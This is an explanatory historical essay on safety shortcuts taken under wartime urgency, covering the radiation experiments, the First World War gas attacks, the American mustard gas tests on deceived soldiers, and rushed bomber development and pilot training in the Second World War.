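# Safety shortcuts taken under wartime and crisis urgency: historical cases and their lessons for AI

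## What is a safety shortcut, and how can one be judged fairly?

Governments in a hurry have often used powerful technologies before they understood or controlled the dangers. They did so with chemical weapons, Second World War aircraft, the atomic bomb and the open-air nuclear tests that followed, and the first crewed spacecraft. Medicines released during epidemics raise the same questions. Uranium mining for the American weapons programme is one example. Miners breathed radon, a radioactive gas, at levels well above those that scientists already knew to be hazardous. The government did not require ventilation or adequately warn the men, and at least several hundred of them died of lung cancer. These findings appear in the *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate this and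 other radiation cases.

Decision-makers take a safety shortcut when, to save time, they leave out or cut short a test, safeguard, review or warning that they knew of or could easily have had. Each part of this definition needs its own evidence. In the mines, the hazard was known and the remedy was ordinary ventilation, but the committee's summary gives no motive for the inaction. Officials can also neglect a safeguard to save money, or because nobody thinks it is their job. Calling a decision a shortcut does not mean it was wrong, since skipping a check can be the right choice when waiting would do more harm than the check would prevent.

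If nobody could have known of a risk, there was no check to leave out. Officials who did not know of a risk but should have are harder to judge. The philosopher Fernando Rudy notes in a paper on culpable ignorance that ignorance usually excuses people, unless they are to blame for being ignorant. On one prominent account, they are to blame only if their ignorance traces back to an earlier choice, such as a decision not to open a report. Rudy thinks this is too restrictive and argues that people can have direct control over their own ignorance. The words "could easily have had" are consistent with Rudy's view. An official too rushed to ask for a test that a laboratory could have run in an afternoon has taken a shortcut, even without consciously deciding against the test.

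A risk that someone accepts after a full review is different from a shortcut. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) describes a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. If he knows all this and goes ahead, he takes a serious risk, but nobody has skipped a check. If his surgeon had skipped a scan to keep a slot in the operating theatre, that would be a shortcut, even if the patient was willing to go ahead.

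A programme can spend money to move faster without taking a shortcut, for example by hiring a night shift, or by building two designs at once and scrapping the worse one. It takes a shortcut when it goes ahead with a step that ought to wait for the result of another. A firm that builds a factory while its drug is still on trial risks only the money spent on the factory, but if it sells the drug before the trial ends, it shifts the risk onto patients.

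### Six questions for every case

1. What did the decision-makers know at the time, and what could they easily have found out?
2. Which check did they leave out or cut short?
3. Who decided?
4. Who bore the risk, and did those people consent?
5. How much time did the omission gain?
6. What happened?

The answers will be incomplete. The Advisory Committee had extraordinary access to government files and identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, yet for the great majority it could find only fragmentary data. How much time the omission saved deserves more attention than it tends to get, because saving time was its purpose. Dropping a test that could have run alongside other work saved no time.

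Informed consent is agreement to bear a risk by someone who has been told about the risk and is free to refuse it. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of American research ethics, derives informed consent from respect for persons. Loyola Marymount University's summary, *Basic Ethical Principles*, describes this respect as both treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to.

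Failing to get consent can wrong people even when it doesn't harm them. In the 1940s American researchers injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients without telling them that they were subjects in an experiment. The doses were small, and the Advisory Committee found no evidence that they injured anyone, but it still concluded that the patients "were wronged even if they were not harmed". The lawyer Michael Yesley adds in *“Ethical Harm” and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Los Alamos Science, 1995) that most of the patients, or others in their place, would probably have agreed if someone had asked. That is a guess, but a reasonable one given the low risk and the patriotic mood of the time. If he is right, the omission looks worse, because asking would have hindered the research very little.

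A signed consent form does not prove that the person understood what they were agreeing to. Some of the present-day research subjects interviewed by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had signed consent forms but did not know that they were taking part in research. For some risks, individual consent cannot work at all, because nobody can collect signatures from everyone downwind. The committee's *ACHRE Report*, in its fourth chapter, does not apply the consent requirement to deliberate releases of radiation into the environment, which raise different ethical issues. For whole populations, it makes more sense to ask whether the authorities warned people, whether people could get out of the way, and whether anyone who represented them had a say in the decision.

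### Traps in judging the past

To avoid judging past officials by present-day standards, the Advisory Committee used three kinds of standard, and the American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996) reprints part of its explanation. The first two were the agencies' own policies and the professional rules widely accepted at the time. The third consists of principles basic enough to apply in any period, such as not deceiving people or inflicting a risk of harm on them. The committee allowed that any of these principles can give way to another when they conflict. A real emergency can therefore count in an official's favour, but somebody has to show that the conflict existed.

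The committee also distinguished between whether an act was wrong and whether the person who did it was to blame. A doctor who followed the customs of a 1940s ward might have done wrong and still have an excuse. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health had a weaker excuse, because all three had recognised early on that research needed the subject's consent. Buchanan (2017), in *The controversy over retrospective moral judgment*, recalls that the members stayed divided throughout on how far to blame individuals, and *Looking Back and Judging Our Predecessors* (1996) criticises their final report for dwelling on wrongdoing and comparatively neglecting culpability. It is easier to assess a decision than a person's character, and the decision is mostly what matters when learning from a case.

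**Hindsight.** People who know how a story ended find it hard to recover the uncertainty that came before, according to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research. In the classic experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as retold in the LessWrong forum entry *Hindsight bias*, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Four groups were first told that one ending was true, with a different ending for each group, and a fifth group was told nothing. Students who had been told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism", according to PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005).

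The finding is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. The third attempt also failed to replicate the finding, but its result is reported in almost the same words as theirs, and the two may well rest on one sample. How strongly hindsight distorts the reading of a short historical text is therefore uncertain. Still, it takes little effort to guard against it by counting as known only what a document or a witness can place before the decision. It also helps to ask how many other warnings the decision-makers received that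 came to nothing, since the one that came true will stand out much more now than it did then.

**Judging by the outcome.** The evidence is firmer here. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, so Aiyer and colleagues repeated it with 692, using the bypass operation. Participants read that the operation had succeeded or failed, then rated the decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the odds of success were the same. Even the few dozen participants who thought the outcome should not count averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

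After a failure, participants also rated a physician's decision lower (0.45) than a patient's (0.90), but after a success they rated the two about the same. People seem to blame someone for gambling with another person's life mainly when the gamble fails, which matters when judging cases where officials gambled and won. Outcomes also affect the judgments of people who investigate accidents. *Investigators are human too*, a paper on safety incidents in health care, reports that the worse the outcome, the more responsibility participants assigned to the staff involved.

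Outcomes can still help in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey's participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the choice from its result. Historians seldom have all that information. When nobody wrote down the odds, a single disaster is weak evidence that they were bad.

A made-up example shows how far outcome and quality can come apart. A government wants to issue a new device at once. There is a 10% chance that the device has a fault that would kill 200 people. A week's test would catch nine faults in ten, in time to fix them, but the week's delay would itself cost two lives. Suppose that 100 governments face this choice and skip the test, and another 100 run it. On average:

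| | 100 governments skip the test | 100 governments run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths in disasters | 2,000 | 200 |
| Deaths from the delay | 0 | 200 |
| All deaths | 2,000 | 400 |

Skipping the test is reckless because it kills five times as many people on average. Yet 90 of the 100 governments that skip it lose nobody, while every government that tests loses at least two people, and one loses 202. Anyone who compared only the results would therefore prefer skipping nine times out of ten. A government that skipped the test five times in a row would still have a 59% chance of losing nobody, and might well conclude that the test was never needed. Sociologists call a habit of this kind the normalization of deviance. But whether skipping is reckless depends on how many people die because of the delay. If the week's delay killed 30 people instead of two, testing would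 lead to an average of 32 deaths per government, against 20 for skipping, and the shortcut would be right.

**Picking only the disasters.** Someone who studied only the eleven disasters in the table would find that ten followed a skipped test. In this example, the conclusion that skipping the test is dangerous happens to be right. But if the test caught nothing and 90 in every 100 governments skipped it, nine in ten disasters would still follow a skipped test. Game Theory 101's *Selecting on the Dependent Variable* illustrates the same problem with drinking water. Nearly everyone who has died drank water, so a study of only the dead would suggest that water kills.

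Professional researchers also make the mistake of choosing cases by their outcomes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome. Geddes reports that the conclusions changed in all three.

The right comparison for avoiding selection bias depends on the question. *Insights and Pitfalls* takes this bias seriously, but warns that its critics themselves get bogged down over which comparison is right. Researchers need cases where shortcuts did no harm to learn how often shortcuts kill, and cases where someone under the same pressure insisted on the check to learn why people take them. Both are harder to find than disasters, which are documented in inquiries and archives. A handful of famous cases can show how a shortcut came about and what harm it did, but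 not how often shortcuts end badly.

### Radiation doses and excess cancers

Several of the cases involve radiation, which the older documents give in roentgens (R), a unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays. The modern unit, the sievert (Sv), measures the dose to a person, weighted for biological harm. The rad measures absorbed energy, and the rem is an older unit for weighted dose. For practical purposes, one roentgen equals one rad and one rem, according to the NRC's *Measuring Radiation*, a guide by the US nuclear regulator. Since 100 rem make one sievert, one roentgen of gamma rays gives the body about 0.01 Sv. This conversion does not work for alpha particles, which plutonium and the decay products of radon give off, because they do more damage for the same absorbed energy.

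For scale, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Radiation Terms and Units* gives today's limit for radiation workers as 0.05 Sv a year, or about 5 R. In an emergency, the guidance is to evacuate or shelter people who would otherwise receive more than 0.01 to 0.05 Sv over four days.

Very high doses of radiation sicken or kill within weeks. Lower doses can cause cancer, usually years later, and a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Scientists therefore estimate excess cancers, those beyond the number a population would have had without the exposure. Much of the evidence comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, among whom solid cancers rise in proportion to dose. The National Academies' *BEIR VII* uses such data to estimate that if 100 people each received 0.1 Sv, about one would develop cancer because of it, while about 42 would develop cancer from other causes.

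Among 10,000 people with that dose, there would be about 100 excess cancers on top of the 4,200 expected anyway, and no doctor could tell which patients had the excess ones. If the same total dose were spread over 100,000 people, at 0.01 Sv each, the estimate would again be 100, provided the risk stays proportional at doses that low. But about 42,000 of those people would be expected to get cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 150, so the exposure could cause 100 cancers without any count of cases ever showing it.

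## What risks did armies take with their own soldiers in developing chemical weapons?

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, the German army released a cloud of chlorine against French and British troops in the first large-scale gas attack of the war. In January the army had tried to test chlorine at a proving ground near Cologne but gave up because the gas was too dangerous. The high command decided to try it in battle instead.

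Fritz Haber, a chemist who directed a research institute in Berlin, helped lead the gas units at the front. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, credits Erich von Falkenhayn, the head of the high command, with the idea of releasing chlorine from cylinders, while other accounts credit Haber. Haber shared some of the danger, and three weeks before the attack a small test cloud seriously injured him and a staff officer.

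The Germans did keep one safeguard. Because the wind would carry the gas, they called off seven attempts when it was wrong. When they finally attacked, the gas reportedly killed about 1,000 men and injured about 5,000, and the survivors panicked. But the high command had doubted the new weapon and had too few reserves ready to push through the gap. A proper trial might have settled those doubts, so skipping one may have kept Germany from breaking through.

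The British responded with their own chlorine attack five months later, at Loos in northern France. The attack supported a larger French offensive. According to The Long, Long Trail's *The Battle of Loos*, the British attacked on ground they had objected to, before they had enough ammunition and heavy guns. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* recounts that General Douglas Haig, who commanded the attack, had favoured a delay.

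At 5.15 on the morning of 25 September, Haig ordered the release. According to the History Learning Site, men on the front line reported that the wind was too calm but were ordered to use the gas anyway. In two accounts of the northern end of the line, the officer there judged that the wind was wrong, but the accounts differ about what happened next. According to Forces War Records, the officer in charge of the 2nd Division's gas refused to release it until he was ordered to, and the wind then blew it back over the British troops. In the History Learning Site's account, the officer at the La Bassée Canal, in the same area, did not release it at all.

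An officer with the 12th Highland Light Infantry, whose report appears in The National Archives' *Gas attack*, wrote that two or three gas cylinders also burst and several others leaked. He blamed the resulting casualties on carelessness, because he thought the men's gas helmets were very good.

The British counted 2,632 gas casualties of their own, about 5% of their 50,000 or more casualties in the battle. Very few of the gassed men died, according to the National Army Museum. Further south, where the wind was favourable, two divisions advanced well. Haig could have let each officer decide by the wind in front of him. Some battalions would then have attacked without gas, which was a real disadvantage, but gas that blew backwards didn't help them either. Overruling the officers kept the attack on schedule but achieved little else.

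### Mustard gas and human skin

As gas masks improved, Germany looked for a poison that did not need to be inhaled. In 1917 Haber argued against using mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year, before its enemies had their own. The army used it anyway that July, and a year later the French were producing it. *Veterans at Risk* (1993), an Institute of Medicine review commissioned by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reports that mustard gas caused almost 400,000 casualties in the war, more than any other chemical agent.

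Mustard gas is an oily liquid that gives off a harmful vapour. It damages DNA within seconds of contact, but the blisters take hours to appear. It burns the eyes, airways and skin, especially in hot and humid weather. A mask protects only the face and lungs, so armies looked for protective ointments and clothing that would keep the vapour out, both between the wars and during the Second World War.

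Before the war, the few human subjects at Edgewood Arsenal, the American chemical warfare centre in Maryland, were mostly staff, including the scientists themselves. According to the Institute of Medicine, American researchers decided in 1942 that they needed many more people, because no animal's injuries matched human ones well enough. They also needed to know how treated clothing would hold up on a sweating, moving body in the tropics. The earliest sign of failure was redness on the skin underneath. These are reasonable grounds for using human subjects, but only in tests that stop at slight redness.

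### The American tests

Over 60,000 US servicemen took part in chemical weapons tests, most of them in patch tests. Researchers put a small amount of mustard or lewisite, an arsenic compound that also blisters the skin, on a man's forearm, then treated one spot with an ointment and left another untreated for comparison. Some of these men later remembered the test only because of a faint scar. At least 4,000 others had much more severe exposures, in gas chambers or on contaminated ground, and this figure is a better estimate of how many men faced serious risk.

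In the chamber tests, which the researchers called "man-break" tests, men in masks and treated suits spent one to four hours in mustard vapour, usually in tropical heat. They then kept the suits on for another 4 to 24 hours. The next day examiners checked their skin for redness. The men went back in every day or every other day until the redness was moderate to intense, which took 4 to 14 sessions in one series.

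In another series, most of the men wore ordinary uniforms with protective braces, so that researchers could compare the skin under the braces with the unprotected skin around it. Patch tests had already compared ointments this way on a few spots of the forearm. In one group of 24 men, 13 developed severe crusted sores on the scrotum, and such injuries took up to a month to heal. The committee also calculated that ordinary mask leakage in the hot, humid chambers would have exposed some men to as much mustard as soldiers encountered on First World War battlefields.

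About 1,000 American servicemen took part in field tests. They crossed contaminated land as if on patrol, dropping to the ground at intervals. Researchers classed their injuries by whether the men would still have been fit to fight. In some tests, nobody wore protective clothing and only some of the men had masks. The Institute of Medicine notes that Britain, Canada and Australia ran similar experiments on their own servicemen.

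The people who made and handled the gas were also at risk. Edgewood Arsenal had more than 1,000 cases of mustard poisoning in two years, most of them from slow leaks. The Chemical Warfare Service had the worst safety record in the War Department in 1942 and 1943, but one of the best by the end of the war. This wartime improvement suggests that many of the earlier injuries were avoidable, although production had also passed its peak.

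### Recruitment and secrecy

Men who had been in the chambers commonly told the committee they had volunteered to "test summer clothing" in return for extra leave. They learned about the gas only when they arrived, and many never learned which gas it was. Charlie Cavell, quoted by Michigan Public (2015), signed up at 19 for two weeks' holiday and realised what he had agreed to once he was locked in the chamber. Some of those who fell ill and wanted to stop said officers threatened them with court martial.

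These are memories from some fifty years later, but a 1943 report by the Naval Research Laboratory, which ran many of the chamber tests, supports them. The laboratory advised against telling the men too much at first, but said staff could tell them "almost anything without affecting their morale" after a few sessions. Staff were to give uncooperative men a short talk and, if necessary, a mild reprimand. They were to play down the symptoms of men the laboratory called malingerers and send them into the chamber. One man's record lists mild laryngitis, a known sign of mustard poisoning, after his third session. He went in twice more, and the final entry is "severe laryngitis".

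The men did not give informed consent as defined earlier, because they had neither the facts nor the freedom to leave. At Camp Sibert in Alabama, the tests had to stop for lack of willing subjects. The official explanation was that commanding officers did not want to lose their men, but an Army historian who was there thought the scars on men returning from the tests might have put others off. If he was right, many men would have refused had they known what was coming, whereas the patients injected with plutonium would probably have agreed. By deceiving the men, the programme therefore gained recruits it might otherwise have had to wait for.

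All the men in the chamber and field tests had orders never to speak about them. Chamber subjects recalled threats of prison, and some had seen photographs of the military prison at Fort Leavenworth. Almost all of them kept the secret for 40 years or more. The Institute of Medicine reports that some denied any exposure even when their doctors asked about mustard gas, and that a few told their wives only on their deathbeds.

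Some tests grouped soldiers by race. *Mustard Gas and American Race-Based Human Experimentation in World War II* (2008), by the historian Susan Smith, identifies at least nine such projects. In one 1944 study, researchers exposed 39 Japanese American and 40 white soldiers to mustard and lewisite over 20 days, according to NPR's *Secret World War II Chemical Experiments Tested Troops By Race*. Other studies used Black and Puerto Rican soldiers and treated white soldiers' reactions as the norm.

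The purpose of these tests is less certain. Smith says in Newswise's *Race-Based Mustard Gas Studies on US Soldiers* that the scientists probably wanted to protect white soldiers better, and she has suggested elsewhere that they were looking for more resistant troops to put at the front. Louis Bessho, one of the Japanese American subjects, told his son that the Army wanted to know whether the gas would work on the Japanese. These explanations could each be true of different projects. NPR asked for records that might have confirmed the motives but had not received them when it published its findings.

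### Illness and the missing follow-up

*Veterans at Risk* concluded that mustard gas causes cancers of the lung, larynx, upper throat and skin. It also linked exposure to asthma, chronic bronchitis, emphysema, lasting eye disease and scarring, and it attributed anxiety and mood disorders to the ordeal of exposure. It found only suggestive evidence that sulfur mustard, the ordinary kind, causes leukaemia, and too little research to say whether exposure causes heart, digestive or neurological diseases.

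Hardly any of this evidence came from the men in the tests, because nobody had followed their health. The committee relied on studies of factory workers in Britain and Japan, casualties of earlier wars, and cancer patients treated with related drugs. Nobody can therefore say how many of the 60,000 became ill because of the tests. The number of exposures probably matters a lot. A National Research Council committee had concluded in 1984 that a single exposure, even a severe one, was not linked to a measurable rise in cancer deaths, while repeated small exposures in factories clearly were. Men who entered the chambers repeatedly were therefore probably at greater risk than men who had one drop put on the arm.

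Army doctors had published findings on lasting damage to the lungs and eyes by 1933. The 1941 manual on treating gas casualties omitted these findings, and the committee could not find out why. The Chemical Warfare Service knew that the tests could do lasting harm. NPR found a commendation praising some of the subjects for risking "pain, discomfort, and possible permanent injury". Yet the laboratories sent men on leave with blisters still on their skin and did not tell them where to find a doctor who understood such injuries.

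Skipping the follow-up looks more like neglect than a shortcut, since most of it would have taken place after the war and skipping it saved no time. The Institute of Medicine suggests that urgency had narrowed attention to immediate injuries, that secrecy later hindered follow-up, and that no agency was clearly responsible. The government remained slow to act after admitting to the experiments in 1991. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Tragic Aftermath of Mustard Gas Experiments in World War II*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had found and offered compensation to only 610 men by 2015. A research librarian at NPR located more than 1,200 in two months, using the department's own list and public records.

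### Bari

On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari, in southern Italy, and sank the *John Harvey*, an American ship with a secret cargo of 2,000 mustard bombs. Mustard spilled into water already covered in oil, and sailors who had abandoned their ships swam through the mixture. Neither the sailors nor the medical staff who treated them knew that there was mustard on the sailors' skin and clothes. Within a day patients and medics had symptoms nobody could explain, and hundreds of civilians were arriving from the town, where a cloud of vapour had drifted.

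The American command at first did not disclose the cause of the injuries because it did not want Germany to learn that the United States had brought mustard gas to Europe. A destroyer that had picked up 30 survivors had to head for another port the next day, with its crew blinded by mustard from the men they had rescued. Colonel Stewart Alexander, a doctor who knew mustard poisoning well, helped improve treatment, but only after the command confirmed the cause.

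More than 600 mustard victims from the harbour received treatment, and 83 of them died. One history puts the deaths among townspeople at close to 1,000, but that figure is much less certain. No one knows how many more would have lived if their doctors had known about the mustard at once. The delay helped keep the mustard secret from the enemy but saved no time, and it harmed patients and rescuers.

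### The case for the tests

The men who ran the tests believed, with reason, that they were saving lives. They remembered the First World War, in which gas killed about 90,000 people and injured about 1.3 million on all sides. There were reports that Japan had used mustard gas in China, and that Germany and Poland had used it against each other in 1939. According to Michigan Public, American intelligence indicated that enemy gas attacks were imminent. *Waiting to Exhale* (2011), a reply to Smith's article, concedes that some of the testing seemed reasonable because chemicals and equipment had changed since 1919.

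The attacks on American troops never came. *Susan L. Smith. Toxic Exposures* (Martini, 2017), a review of Smith's later book, quotes her as writing that no combatant in the Second World War used mustard gas directly against enemy forces. This is hard to square with the evidence about Japan in China, but it is broadly right for Europe, where the only well-documented mass casualties from the gas were at Bari. It would be outcome bias to conclude that the tests were unnecessary, because an army that expects gas needs suits that work, and good protection may even have made an attack less likely. The tests also produced useful measurements. For example, suits worn through drills lasting from one day to six weeks still protected men for about one to two hours. But American troops never had to rely on the suits in a gas attack, so the number of lives they might have saved is a guess.

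The programme was also partly offensive. NPR found that the Army's head of chemical warfare had approved a plan to use gas against Japan that could have killed five million people. Doctors began treating cancer patients with nitrogen mustard in 1942, and chemotherapy is sometimes credited to chemical warfare research as another benefit. The treatment grew out of experiments on mice at Yale, and the gas chamber tests on soldiers contributed nothing to it.

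The threat can justify testing suits on people who know the risk. It is a much weaker excuse for lying to them, although honesty might have slowed recruitment, and it does not excuse abandoning them afterwards. The committee's members at first tried to make allowance for the war and for the late arrival of the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for research on people that dates only from 1947. They changed their minds when they found that the same neglect continued long after the war and the Code. Between 1950 and 1975, about 6,700 people took part in American tests, mostly of nerve agents and drugs such as LSD, and an Army inspector's report documented the abuses in 1975.

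Britain also went on testing. In May 1953 Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, died at Porton Down, the British chemical warfare centre, after scientists put the nerve agent sarin on his arm. An inquest held in secret that year returned a verdict of misadventure. A second inquest, in 2004, ruled that he had been unlawfully killed.

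## What did hurried aircraft development and pilot training cost in the Second World War?

Between December 1941 and August 1945, flying accidents inside the United States killed 14,903 people in the Army Air Forces, the forerunner of today's US Air Force. The figure comes from wartime tables in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011). Mireles (2024) counts more than 15,530 deaths for all of 1941 through 1945. Flying was dangerous in peacetime too, so haste did not cause all of these deaths. It contributed because factories delivered aircraft before anyone had finished testing them, and flying schools rushed beginners into fast, heavy aircraft.

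### The B-29

The B-29 was a very large four-engined Boeing bomber with a pressurised cabin and remote-controlled guns. The programme cost more than the atomic bomb project. The Army normally tested an aircraft before buying it in quantity. With Boeing's earlier B-17, it waited six months after the first successful flight before ordering thirteen, and the first of those took another year to arrive. But in May 1941 it authorised Boeing to mass-produce the B-29 based on blueprints and a wooden mock-up. By the first flight, sixteen months later, it had 1,664 on order, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history.

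General Henry Arnold, the head of the air forces, estimated that the normal process could not deliver the B-29 before 1945. The B-17's timetable leads to a similar estimate, with the first production B-29 arriving in March 1944 instead of July 1943 and the first bombing mission taking place in about February 1945 instead of June 1944. The early order gained roughly eight months by this comparison. It may have gained much more, since Boyne, in *The B-29's Battle of Kansas*, suggests that each of the major new features might have taken five years to test.

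Ordering untested aircraft risked money and, above all, scarce materials, but it did not in itself hurt anybody. One B-29 airframe used as much material as eleven P-51 fighters. The Army also paid another company to develop the B-32 in case the B-29 failed, and only fifteen B-32s saw combat. Like building a factory while a drug is still in trials, this was expensive but not a safety shortcut. The danger began when crews had to fly aircraft with faults that engineers already knew about.

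The worst of these was the Wright R-3350 engine, which frequently failed or caught fire. Wright had moved engineers to a more complicated engine in 1939 and had to bring them back when the R-3350 became urgent, according to HistoryNet. At the end of December 1942, the second prototype had a serious engine fire on its first flight. Edmund "Eddie" Allen, Boeing's leading test pilot, got it back to the airport, and mechanics replaced its engines with those from the first prototype. By 18 February 1943 the aircraft had flown only eight times, for a total of less than seven and a half hours, according to This Day in Aviation's *18 February 1943, 12:26 p.m., Pacific War Time*.

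On the ninth flight, fire spread from the engines into the wings and the aircraft crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. The crash killed Allen and the ten others on board, nineteen people in the plant and a firefighter. Investigators found that the engines were defective and that Wright's quality control was unacceptable, according to Ortensie in *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress*. Allen had made the first flights of more than 30 new models, according to Robbins in *Eddie Allen and the B-29*, and knew the risks of his work, but the workers in the plant had no say in the risk to them.

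The crash delayed the programme by several months while engineers reduced the fire hazards, as the Apollo 1 fire later delayed the Moon programme. If Boeing and the Army had stopped to do this work after the December fire, they might have lost the same amount of time but saved the lives of the company's most experienced B-29 crew.

### The rush in Kansas

B-29 production began while engineers were still changing the design, so finished aircraft went to airfields in Kansas for modification. Of the 97 built by January 1944, only 16 were fit to fly. Arnold had told President Roosevelt that the bombing of Japan from China would start on 1 March, and Roosevelt, who had made promises to the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek, was annoyed that it would take even that long. When Arnold visited Kansas in March, he called the situation a "disgrace to the Army Air Force". The Army sent more than 600 contractors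 to help, according to *A Case Study in Modernization* (Prichard, 2022), and they worked on the aircraft in wind and snow. About 150 B-29s had left for India by the end of April.

Five B-29s crashed near Karachi within two days when their engines failed in the heat. The Army's flying safety office examined 29 B-29 crashes up to May and traced 14 directly to the engines and their systems. Army engineers then found loose valve seats and faulty metal in the valves. Ortensie reports that the engineers blamed the loose seats on "pressure that has been brought to bear on the contractor" to meet delivery dates.

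The first raid on Japan followed on 15 June. Of the 68 B-29s that took off, 47 reached the target, a steelworks, and did only slight damage. Seven were lost, mostly to mechanical and other operational failures. The Army moved the campaign to the Mariana Islands that autumn because it could supply far more aircraft there. The early order had saved important months, but the last rush in Kansas gained a few weeks of ineffective bombing and some encouragement for China.

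### The B-26

The Army also bought the B-26, a two-engined bomber made by the Glenn L. Martin Company, before one had been built. Its designers had chosen a small wing because they expected it to fly at about 400 miles per hour. The engine they wanted could not be ready in time, so the expected speed fell to 324, but they had no time to redesign the wing. The Army then added armour, guns and leakproof fuel tanks. A heavy aircraft with a small wing has to land fast, which leaves an inexperienced pilot little room for error.

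The first B-26 flew in November 1940, and by April 1941 the Army had grounded all of them because the landing gear kept failing. In September it told Martin to fit a longer wing, but the company's Baltimore factory delivered 981 aircraft before the first one with the new wing, according to the U.S. Army Air Forces' *Case History of B-26 Airplane Project* (1945). The delay was in getting a known fix onto a production line that nobody wanted to interrupt. The Army had ordered the change long before the wing appeared, although Senator Harry Truman may have helped; a popular story, repeated in Weapons and Warfare's *The Martin B-26 Marauder*, credits him with forcing it on a reluctant Martin.

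Crews called the B-26 the "Widow Maker". At MacDill Field in Florida, trainees crashed as many as 15 in 30 days. In April 1942 a board under General Carl Spaatz spent four days investigating the problem. It listed the changes needed to make the B-26 safe and found it unfit for operations without them, but recommended that production continue. Martin, the manufacturer, stopped production until May while it made changes. The Army considered scrapping the B-26 twice more that year, but better training and the modifications made it usable. By 1944 it had the lowest combat loss rate of any American aircraft in Europe, under 0.5 per cent per mission.

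The Army bought both the B-26 and the B-25, two-engined bombers of the same period, from drawings without a prototype, but the B-26 was more dangerous. In 1942 it had 162 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the United States, against 104 for the B-25, which pilots liked. Over the whole war, accidents in the B-26 killed about twice as many people per hour flown. Since the Army bought both aircraft the same way, the purchase method doesn't explain the difference. The B-26 had a demanding design, and the Army gave it to inexperienced pilots before Martin had corrected it.

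### The He 162

Germany cut development much shorter with the Heinkel He 162, a small jet fighter built largely of wood because metal was scarce. Officials inspected a mock-up on 23 September 1944 and ordered the aircraft within days, planning to build 1,000 a month. When it flew on 6 December, some of the glued wood came apart and a landing gear door broke off.

Four days later the test pilot Gotthard Peter demonstrated the same aircraft to officials at high speed. It lost an aileron, one of the hinged surfaces that control roll, and crashed, killing him. HistoryNet attributes the accident to the glue in the wing. The first flight had been a clear warning, and inspecting the joints on the ground would have taken very little time. We Are the Mighty's *This wooden jet fighter showed just how desperate Germany was* reports that testing continued after the crash without a fix for the glue.

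Germany planned for members of the Hitler Youth to fly the He 162 after brief training, mostly in gliders. But the few aircraft that saw combat had experienced pilots, according to Ingenium's *Heinkel He 162A-1 Volksjäger*. Fewer than 150 of the aircraft reached German airfields, too few to affect the war. The RAF Museum's *Heinkel He 162A-2 VN679* adds that the programme used slave labour.

### Deaths in training

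The US War Department said publicly that it expected more accidents as it expanded the air force. *Expect Rise in Air Accidents*, a newspaper report from early in the expansion, quotes the department's explanation that the average pilot would have less experience. Training killed 13 in every 1,000 Army student pilots before the war and 20 in every 1,000 during it, according to Time's *Death in Training*.

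The U.S. Air Force tables give the number of accidents in the United States per 100,000 flying hours:

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | 55 | 39 | 25 | 23 |
| B-25 | 104 | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| B-26 | 162 | 65 | 37 | 31 |
| B-29 | – | 72 | 59 | 34 |
| P-40 (fighter) | 507 | 297 | 127 | 115 |
| All aircraft | 71 | 64 | 45 | 43 |

An accident here means anything from a fatal crash to damage that took ten hours' work to repair. The B-29's accident rate for 1943 is based on only five accidents. Training aircraft had about half of the accidents but about a quarter of the deaths, so most of the dead were in combat aircraft and other larger types.

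The accident rate rose about 40%, from 51 in the year to June 1940 to 71 in 1942. Time's *Glad to be Wrong* reported as good news that the 1942 rate was below the average for the 1930s, but that average included the much higher rates of the early 1930s, before the rate fell steeply.

In the year to June 1940, 10 people died per 100,000 flying hours. The wartime average was 16. At the earlier rate, wartime flying would have killed about 9,600 people, roughly 5,000 fewer than it did. That difference is only a rough estimate of the deaths caused by haste. Some of the increase came from larger crews, since the average fatal crash killed 2.1 people in 1942 and 2.7 in 1945. On the other hand, flying might have kept getting safer if peace had lasted.

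Losses outside combat missions were also heavy overseas. Tillman (2011) reports that the Army lost 43,581 aircraft abroad, 22,948 of them on combat missions. Enemy attacks on airfields must have destroyed some of the others, so not all of them were accidents. In Britain, about 55,500 men of RAF Bomber Command died in the war, and roughly 8,000, or one in seven, died outside operations, mostly in flying accidents. Many of the men trained in worn-out aircraft that front-line squadrons no longer wanted.

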